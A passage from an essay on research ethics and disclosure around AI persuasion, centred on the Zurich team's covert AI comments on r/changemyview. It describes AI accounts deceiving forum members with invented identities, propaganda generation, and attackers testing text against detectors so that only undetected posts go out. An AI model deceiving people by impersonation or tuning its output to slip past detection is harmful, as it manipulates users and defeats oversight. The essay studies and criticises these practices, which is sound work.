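Some of the anger came from the announcement rather than the comments themselves. Anyone who accepts the duty to debrief has to count distress at learning the truth as a harm of the study, even if the researchers might have caused less distress by never telling anyone. If the truth is likely to anger people, that is also some evidence that they would not have agreed to take part.

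### "Attackers can do this already"

The researchers also argued that their study gave nobody a new power to do harm, because the technology is available to anyone. Trott replies that scientists should hold themselves to a higher standard than what already happens on the internet. Alpert and Adams (2025) agree in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. They accept that bad people will keep using AI this way, but think universities should set a better example.

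By this argument, the study could also demonstrate little except how well such misuse works on a live forum. The deleted posts and the untested false identities make the team's measurements hard to interpret. The broad conclusion was no surprise, and Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that it "jibes with what laboratory experiments have found". Still, the moderators went too far in saying that the research "demonstrates nothing new".

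A reader of Retraction Watch suggested another version of the argument, that the study may not have added much harm if automated manipulation was already common on the forum. But the team compared its AI with supposedly human commenters, so the more bots there were among them, the less the comparison would show about people. Defending the study this way would therefore undermine its main result.

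### Social challenge studies

In a medical challenge study, researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease under controlled conditions, for instance to test a vaccine. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare this with what they call social challenge studies, which deliberately expose people or communities to social risks such as misinformation, bots or deception. They suggest borrowing safeguards from medicine. The table applies some of these safeguards to r/changemyview.

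| Medical safeguard | Equivalent on the forum | What the Zurich team did |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Consent, or a justified waiver with the community's approval | Asked neither members nor moderators |
| Lowest useful dose | As few comments as possible, with little emotional weight | Posted 1,783 comments, some about rape and abuse |
| Screening of volunteers | Avoiding people who seem vulnerable | Screened posts by date of subject, with no reported check for vulnerability |
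| Isolation | Limiting who else sees the comments | Posted in public |
| Care and follow-up | Debriefing, correction and later checks for harm | Planned a debriefing but did not follow up with posters |

The idea of a dose is especially useful here because the team seems to have deceived hundreds more people after it had its main answer. It wrote its draft results while its accounts were still posting. At the average rate in that draft, 100 of the accounts' comments would win about 15 deltas, compared with about 3 for 100 human replies, and that gap is already too large to be explained by luck. The draft covered 1,061 posts, but the accounts eventually made 1,783 comments.

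The team did need more comments to compare its three ways of writing them. But personalized replies succeeded 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small requires more than 20,000 comments in each group. The experiment was therefore larger than necessary to show that AI persuades people, but far too small to show whether profiling gives it a slight advantage. The team could have learned both things from a planned check partway through.

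When researchers use deception and can't protect people during a study, Sen and colleagues give them six duties:

- Justify the deception to an oversight board.
- Show that no less harmful method exists.
- Keep exposure limited in scope, frequency and emotional weight.
- Prepare a debriefing, when possible, and let people withdraw their data.
- Get approval from the platform, its administrators or moderators if individual consent is impossible.
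- Be open about how they did the study and what its limits are.

The Zurich team partly met the last of these by preregistering its plan and publishing its instructions to the models. It fell short on the others. For example, it applied to an ethics committee, but the committee asked for a better justification, and the team later changed the design without consulting the committee again.

Sen and colleagues ask whether the alternatives to an experiment without consent would provide knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. They don't require that there be no alternatives at all, since researchers can nearly always run a simulation or use existing data. This standard helps the Zurich team, because no laboratory is as realistic as Reddit. But it also requires researchers to document which alternatives they considered and why each fell short. The team's general remark that consent-based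 experiments lack realism doesn't meet that requirement for each of its research questions.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, described in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), are closer to the medical model. Participants got a warning, a controlled exposure and then a correction, with the correction taking the place of treatment.

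Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the medical comparison has limits. Doctors can measure a dose of a virus, but there is no unit for exposure to deception, and it is unclear who counts as a "healthy" volunteer on the internet. Some harms can still be measured. They cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3 percent. Offering people a choice between the conspiracy theory and another explanation mostly removed the effect. If an ordinary survey can change beliefs, researchers who argue with people in secret have even more reason to check on them later.

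### Flawed code and altered news feeds

In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested how well the maintainers of Linux, an open-source operating system, review the changes, or patches, that other programmers send them. According to Sen and colleagues, the Minnesota researchers sent patches that looked harmless but contained flaws, without telling the maintainers or first getting proper approval. The episode led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science.

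Like the Zurich team, these researchers imitated an attack to reveal a weakness, and the test worked only if the reviewers didn't know about it. They had a somewhat better case, because checking patches for flaws is part of a maintainer's job, so the experiment tested a defence directly, whereas the people who posted on r/changemyview had no such role. But a flawed patch that slipped through could have endangered everyone who used the software.

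Both teams could have asked someone in charge for permission. Companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails, with the approval of managers who keep the test secret. A few senior Linux maintainers could have approved a similar test and made sure that no flawed code reached users. Reddit could have let researchers test its detection systems, with staff ready to remove any account that caused trouble.

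Facebook's emotional contagion study shows that the owner's permission is not enough. For one week in 2012, the company altered users' news feeds to see whether more or less positive content would change what they posted, and found a slight effect. Alpert and Adams say the study involved more than 689,000 users, and recall that people defended it after the outcry in 2014 by saying it complied with Facebook's data policy. Sen and colleagues reject this kind of defence because using a website is not meaningful agreement to take part in research.

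Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Atlantic that the Facebook study pales in comparison with the Reddit one, which "felt a lot more personal". She is surely right about how each person was treated. Facebook was already choosing what people saw and changed only the selection, whereas the Zurich accounts posted lies in reply to people's own posts. But Facebook experimented on about 450 times as many people as there were discussions in the released Reddit comments, and even a slight effect on mood could matter to a few people in a group that large. Facebook also had no community representatives who could speak for its users, while the Zurich team had the opportunity to ask Reddit's moderators.

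### Critics and defenders

The study has many critics. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology for more than two decades, called it the worst violation of internet-research ethics she had ever seen. Fiesler, in a post quoted by Retraction Watch, wrote that manipulating people without consent is "not 'low risk'" and that the forum's reaction showed the study had caused harm.

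Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum itself. People go there to have their assumptions challenged, and she asked whether it could still serve that purpose if they no longer trusted that they were talking to other people. This loss of trust would be a harm even if no single comment upset anyone, and an ethics committee that considers only individual participants will miss it. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and prohibit researchers from impersonating people in places meant for debate.

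*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025), from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, counts two more groups among those harmed: the marginalised people whom the AI impersonated, and other researchers, who depend on public trust. The damage to researchers may last, because the coalition reports that technology companies have cited earlier scandals, including the Facebook study, when restricting research in the public interest, even though these companies experiment on their own users.

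The coalition asks ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about research with generative AI. It also wants regulators and companies to support transparency about all digital experiments on the public, whoever runs them. This would address a complaint that defenders of the study could fairly make: academics face outrage for experiments they disclose, even if late, while companies do the same things with less oversight. That double standard is a better reason to scrutinise companies than to excuse academics.

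Published defences by outsiders are much rarer. The university argued against suppressing the results, but that is separate from whether the team should have run the study. One of the researchers told Giovanni Spitale, a fellow Zurich scholar who opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. Such threats may have discouraged others from defending the study.

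The clearest outside defences are reader comments under Retraction Watch's report. One reader argued that the members' trust was "deceptive and misplaced to begin with", so the study did them a service by breaking it. The argument has some merit, since people who wrongly believe everyone on a forum is human are easier to manipulate. But the moderators could have warned members with a notice. Deceiving people first may make a warning more memorable, but it also teaches them to distrust the real survivors and counsellors who post there.

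Another reader asked why it matters who wrote a comment if its words had an effect. Authorship matters a great deal for testimony, which readers believe because of who observed the events, though it may matter very little for a pure argument. Alpert and Adams add that we can ask a human what they want and judge their motives, but we can't tell why a program argues as it does.

### What secrecy has to add

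The researchers compared the total benefit of their study with its total harm. But they could have obtained much of that benefit with consent, so it can't count in favour of secrecy. A secret experiment is justified only if

(knowledge from the secret design − knowledge from the best consenting design) > (harm of the secret design − harm of the consenting design).

Nobody can measure these quantities on one scale, but subtracting what a study with consent could show narrows the question. The best such study here would probably combine a private debate forum, whose members know that some accounts may be fake, with a separate test of Reddit's detection systems, run with the company's cooperation. It would leave out only the reactions of people who never volunteered and suspect nothing.

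That knowledge has some value, because a warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested could make a study with consenting participants understate the danger by a factor of two. The Reddit team avoided this error by keeping its experiment secret, but the deleted posts leave the study's success rate uncertain by about the same factor.

People in some 1,500 discussions argued with or read comments by authors who did not exist. The forum's members now have to wonder who is real, and researchers will find it harder to gain people's trust. The extra knowledge was not worth these harms, and would not have been even if every comment had been as mild as the ones Bartlett found himself agreeing with.

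A more modest secret experiment might have been justified if the moderators had agreed to it and announced that research was under way, with a way to opt out. The AI would have made arguments without inventing a life story, and the team would have built no profiles, stopped once it had a clear answer and written to every poster afterwards. Hurst said that, as a reviewer, she would have asked for the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing with a chance to opt out, so she apparently did not think secrecy alone ruled the study out. This version could not measure the effect of false identities, which real manipulators would certainly use, so researchers would have to study those on the private forum.

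Another of Retraction Watch's readers used an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok to propose something closer to consent. A government can't reveal its war plans, but it can ask citizens whether it may keep such plans secret. Similarly, researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept occasional undisclosed experiments, without saying when or on what. The reader suspected that most members of r/changemyview would refuse, in which case the researchers would have to look for a forum that agreed.

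## What to publish and what to withhold

Researchers who have demonstrated a misuse of AI have to decide how much to reveal. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared person. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea, even if the idea is already public.

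Attention hazards weaken the Zurich team's argument that its study gave nobody a new ability. Attackers have many ways to do harm and have to search for the best ones, so a study that points to a promising method can help them even if they could already use that method.

Secrecy has risks too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

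### Four levels of disclosure

Researchers can reveal that a method works, how well and why it works, and the materials needed to repeat it. Each of these disclosures benefits defenders and attackers differently.

| What researchers reveal | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the method works | A warning, if the threat was not already obvious | Confidence that an attempt is worthwhile |
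| How well it works | A way to rank this threat against others | A way to choose between methods and drop the weak ones |
| Why it works | Signs to look for and weaknesses to fix | Principles for improving the method and adapting it to new topics |
| Prompts, data, code and trained models | The means to check the result and to build and test defences | The means to use the method without developing it |

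Knowing that something is possible can be valuable by itself. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Another demonstration that AI can persuade people has no such effect, because propagandists already use chatbots and defenders already know this.

Measurements of how well a method works are more useful to both the public and propagandists. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed anyone's views. Publishing this result seems worthwhile, because people who worry about AI companies secretly steering their users learn that this threat is less urgent, while propagandists learn only not to waste money on that approach.

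Explanations of how AI persuades can favour attackers, at least at first. In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades best when it offers many factual claims. A propagandist can apply that finding by adding a sentence to a prompt, while a company using it for defence has to build a system that checks claims across a huge number of conversations. But the finding also helps a health agency correct a false belief about vaccines, and it gives regulators a reason to pay more attention to accuracy than to personal profiling.

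### When publication favours attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research will reduce or increase misuse. The judgment depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they are able to use it. It also depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it would cost to spread.

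Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who nearly had it already. Code helps less capable people, since an expert could write it after reading the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

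Withholding code therefore does little to stop a government with its own AI researchers. It could do more to slow lone operators like those Anthropic found in Kenya and Bangladesh, who managed without a large organisation but might have benefited from a ready-made system.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. They would exclude the common argument that publication makes no difference because another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that argument, and the whole field would then publish everything.

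Much of the case for openness in AI comes from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. This works well because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically. Publication is less helpful where the fix is expensive. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

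Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits useful social habits. They mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People rely on recognising each other by voice, and giving that up would be disruptive. Similarly, members of r/changemyview could guard against invented rape survivors only by doubting real ones too.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it "in a significant fraction of cases". They reason from general features of the field and do not measure what happened after particular papers came out, so the size of that fraction is unknown.

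Developers can also fix some of the flaws that let people misuse AI persuasion. When Kowal's team showed Google that Gemini would argue for extreme acts, the company made the model much less willing to do so. Researchers who find a flaw like this can tell the developer first and publish the details after a fix, as is the custom in computer security. That doesn't work for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or for the human tendency to trust a personal story, because the developer can't fix either one.

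### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce convincing fake news, product reviews and comments. According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, OpenAI released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the largest in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays were meant to leave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

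OpenAI also gave outside partners access for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model, using a 10-point scale. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the final release that the small gain in credibility from the large version to the largest had made it more inclined to release the largest.

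A weakness of this reasoning is that a developer that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a long series of small increases without considering the total. The last step added only 0.19 points, but the two steps together added 0.84.

Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could plausibly adapt the model in the same way. Partner access let them warn OpenAI with little harm to anyone else, because they did not have to expose the public to the propaganda.

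OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose, for example, that the model wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, and that the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human comments (an invented figure). It would catch 95 of the AI comments but also flag 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged comments would be human-written.

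OpenAI released the detector although it acknowledged that adversaries could use it to avoid detection. This is a real danger, because attackers can test their text and post only what the detector misses. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that generates fake news, tried this with its own detector. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was first trained on many of them.

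#### Whether the delay helped

Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help. But the students were trained in computer science, so while their success shows that other skilled people could have built the model, it doesn't show that a typical propagandist could have.

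By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". This doesn't show that the staged release worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, or few people may have wanted to misuse a model that still wrote rather unreliable text. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it partly as practice, on the grounds that if the field was going to need examples of how to handle dangerous research, someone had to create them.

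Any protection from the delay was brief. The Middlebury researchers had to train GPT-2 on extremist writing, but *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that users without specialised technical knowledge could get GPT-3 to write extremist text from short prompts.

From June 2020, OpenAI let developers and researchers use GPT-3 through an online service but did not let them download it. The company could therefore watch for misuse and end people's access.

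Monitoring also showed that some of the original fears were misplaced. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk.

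OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five propaganda operations that used its models. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using OpenAI's services. In 2019 OpenAI was right that AI would make propaganda easier to produce, but it decided what to withhold before anyone knew whether production was the main obstacle for propagandists.

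### What persuasion researchers release now

Hackenburg and colleagues published the code and replication materials for *The Levers*, and their supplement includes the models' full instructions on how to persuade. Other teams can therefore check some of the most important results in the field, and developers can run the same tests on newer models.

In the same paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that attackers with limited computing resources could use their training methods to build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards that companies put on their own models. They trained the model that picked the most persuasive replies through OpenAI's service, so they had no model file to publish. But they describe the method in enough detail for an expert to attempt something similar.

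Data is the expensive part. At nine minutes each, the average length in the experiments, the 56,283 conversations behind that model took about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour for that time would cost roughly £100,000, which a government could easily afford but a lone propagandist probably couldn't. Releasing a collection of that size is therefore a much more serious decision than releasing a prompt, which anyone could write in a few minutes.

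Dönmez and Falenska (*I understand your perspective*, 2026) also published their code and data. To study why language models are persuasive, they had models reply to old posts from r/changemyview and compared these replies with human replies that had won deltas. The AI replies expressed trust in the poster far more often, typically with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. In 83 of 100 comparisons, paid raters thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind.

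In their ethics statement, Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that developers could use these findings to train more persuasive models for harmful purposes, and they "advise against such efforts". That advice will not stop anyone who means harm. A better defence of publication is that the findings give attackers little to rely on. The raters guessed how someone else would react, and their preference for AI replies did not seem to depend on whether those replies combined trust with knowledge. The study describes how AI replies differ from human ones but does not establish which difference makes them persuasive.

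#### Claims that a paper helps attackers little

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three language models to write propaganda. Classification software labelled 99 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, along with 77 percent of those by Llama 3.1. They printed their prompts in an appendix, but the dataset they used for further training is available only on request.

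They argue that the study "may only be marginally helpful" to malicious actors because the experiment was simple. Its simplicity partly supports this claim, since an attacker could easily have thought of asking a chatbot for propaganda. But it also means that an unskilled attacker can use whatever the paper reveals. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the argument needs evidence that attackers already have the knowledge, as well as evidence that it is easy to apply.

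Misuse reports by OpenAI and Anthropic describe propagandists who already ask chatbots for articles, comments and false news stories, so publishing a basic prompt for propaganda gives them almost no help. The paper's list of which models complied and which refused may be slightly more useful to them by saving some trial and error, but it gives developers the same information about their own products.

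The benefit to defenders is limited too. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to avoid propaganda, and their best method reduced the share of its articles that the software classified as propaganda from 77 to 10 percent. But a propagandist who runs a downloaded copy can leave that training out.

The dataset is a harder case. It pairs propagandistic articles with non-propagandistic ones on the same subject, and Jose and colleagues used it to teach a model to prefer the neutral version. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defensive knowledge can sometimes serve an attack. Here, an attacker could use the propagandistic articles as examples to imitate. Sharing the dataset on request can reduce this risk, but only if somebody checks who is asking. The paper's ethics statement restricts the dataset to research and development but doesn't explain how its creators would enforce that.

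Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) released much more. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* describes DeepDebater, a team of AI agents that prepares and delivers both sides of an American competitive debate. The researchers published all the code and encourage readers to run it on their own computers. A complete debate costs $1 to $3 in computing fees, or $20 to $50 with animated speakers.

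Their paper also lists ways to misuse such a system, including fraud, political messages aimed at individuals, and flooding forums to create the appearance of popular agreement. They write that they did not set out to produce "a turnkey persuasion system". But a reader only has to supply a topic and run a notebook to get a full debate, so the system is close to turnkey for its intended use.

The evidence that DeepDebater would persuade the public is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Five debate coaches rated the quality of its arguments at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for human ones, and an AI judge picked it as the winner in 17 of 20 simulated debates. Nobody tested whether it changes ordinary people's minds. The material it cites also stops in 2022, and long speeches full of citations are an odd format for social media. The release may well be harmless, but Roush and colleagues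 did not show this before publishing the code.

CounterCloud's maker announced what the propaganda system could do and how much it cost, but did not release it to the public. Officials and journalists could understand the warning without a copy of the system.

#### Testing the claim

Researchers could measure how much a publication helps attackers by asking people with ordinary computer skills to produce persuasive messages on a harmless topic. A random half would get the paper and its materials, while the others could use only a search engine and a chatbot. Consenting readers would report their views before and after reading the messages. If both groups' messages were equally persuasive and cost about the same to produce, that would be good evidence that the publication gives attackers little extra help. Testing the prompts, the data and the trained model separately would show which of them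 helped.

Such a test is too expensive to run for every paper, but it would make sense for trained persuasive models and large collections of successful conversations, because these save an attacker the most work. Until someone has tested them, their creators can share them with teams whose identity and purpose they have checked. Effect sizes and simple prompts are safe enough to publish, since attackers can get the prompts easily and the public needs the effect sizes to judge how worried to be.

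It is also hard to tell in advance which materials are dangerous. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 papers on language technology, chosen for their potential for misuse. The materials judged open to misuse included datasets, methods and tools, among them tools for detecting bias and datasets for analysing sentiment. Hashemi and colleagues only simulated the misuse, so they can't say how much harm would follow. Still, most people wouldn't think to withhold a tool for making AI fairer, and a rule that covered all such materials would block a lot of useful work.

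### The dispute over publishing the Reddit study

One reason to withhold research is that its findings might help attackers. Another is that publication might reward researchers for treating people badly. The CMV Mod Team, which moderates the forum where the Reddit study took place, objected to publication for the second reason. The moderators argued that publishing the study would encourage more researchers to intrude on online communities, and that "non-publication of findings is a reasonable consequence" for those who do.

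The moderators thought the study showed nothing new, so they could hardly have argued that its findings were dangerous. They were right not to rely on that argument, because even the specially trained model, which would have been the most valuable to steal, did worse than the ordinary ones.

The two reasons call for different remedies. If findings would help attackers, no one should publish them, including independent researchers. If the concern is rewarding the original team, other people can release the findings as long as that team gets no credit. This is why the moderators could oppose a paper while leaving the AI comments online, with a list of the accounts still active, so that members could read the comments in context. The researchers had no right to a publication comparable to the members' right to know what had happened to them.

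The University of Zurich, which considered the study's risks minimal, replied that suppressing publication was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights the study yields". Proportionality is a reasonable test, but the university weighed the wrong risk. Any trauma from reading the comments had already occurred, and a paper reporting averages would hardly add to it. The moderators were worried about future experiments on other communities, and the university's statement on publication, as they quoted it, does not address whether a successful paper would lead other teams to copy the method.

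A related danger is what Bostrom calls a template hazard, which arises when people imitate a bad example, sometimes without realising it. A paper in a respected journal would have shown younger researchers that a team can break a forum's rules, apologise afterwards and still advance its members' careers.

The university's argument would be stronger if it proposed penalising the researchers in some other way and letting the public have the results. But the only penalty the university reported was a formal warning to the principal investigator, which is mild compared with the professional value of a widely cited paper. Without a more serious sanction, refusing publication was one of the few deterrents left, and the ethics committee had no power to block publication.

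Nobody has measured how well this deterrent works. It should work best on academics, who depend on publications. It would not have stopped Kilcher, who could put his bots in a video, or Kramer, who wanted news coverage. It could also backfire by making researchers less willing to admit to an experiment that went wrong. This seems a smaller risk for studies intended for journals, because researchers can't publish there without describing what they did.

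The researchers gave up on publishing, but much of the information came out anyway. Their draft had already circulated, 404 Media reprinted some of their instructions to the models, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the comments that the moderators later released. The public learned from these sources how often the AI had invented an identity.

The released comments still do not show which method produced each one. The Zurich team could have filled this gap without benefiting from it, by giving an independent group the missing labels and the record of deltas, with user profiles removed. That group could have published its own analysis without listing the original researchers as authors. It would first have needed to contact the people whose reactions the team had counted and let them withdraw, since they had not agreed to the experiment or to a second study of it.
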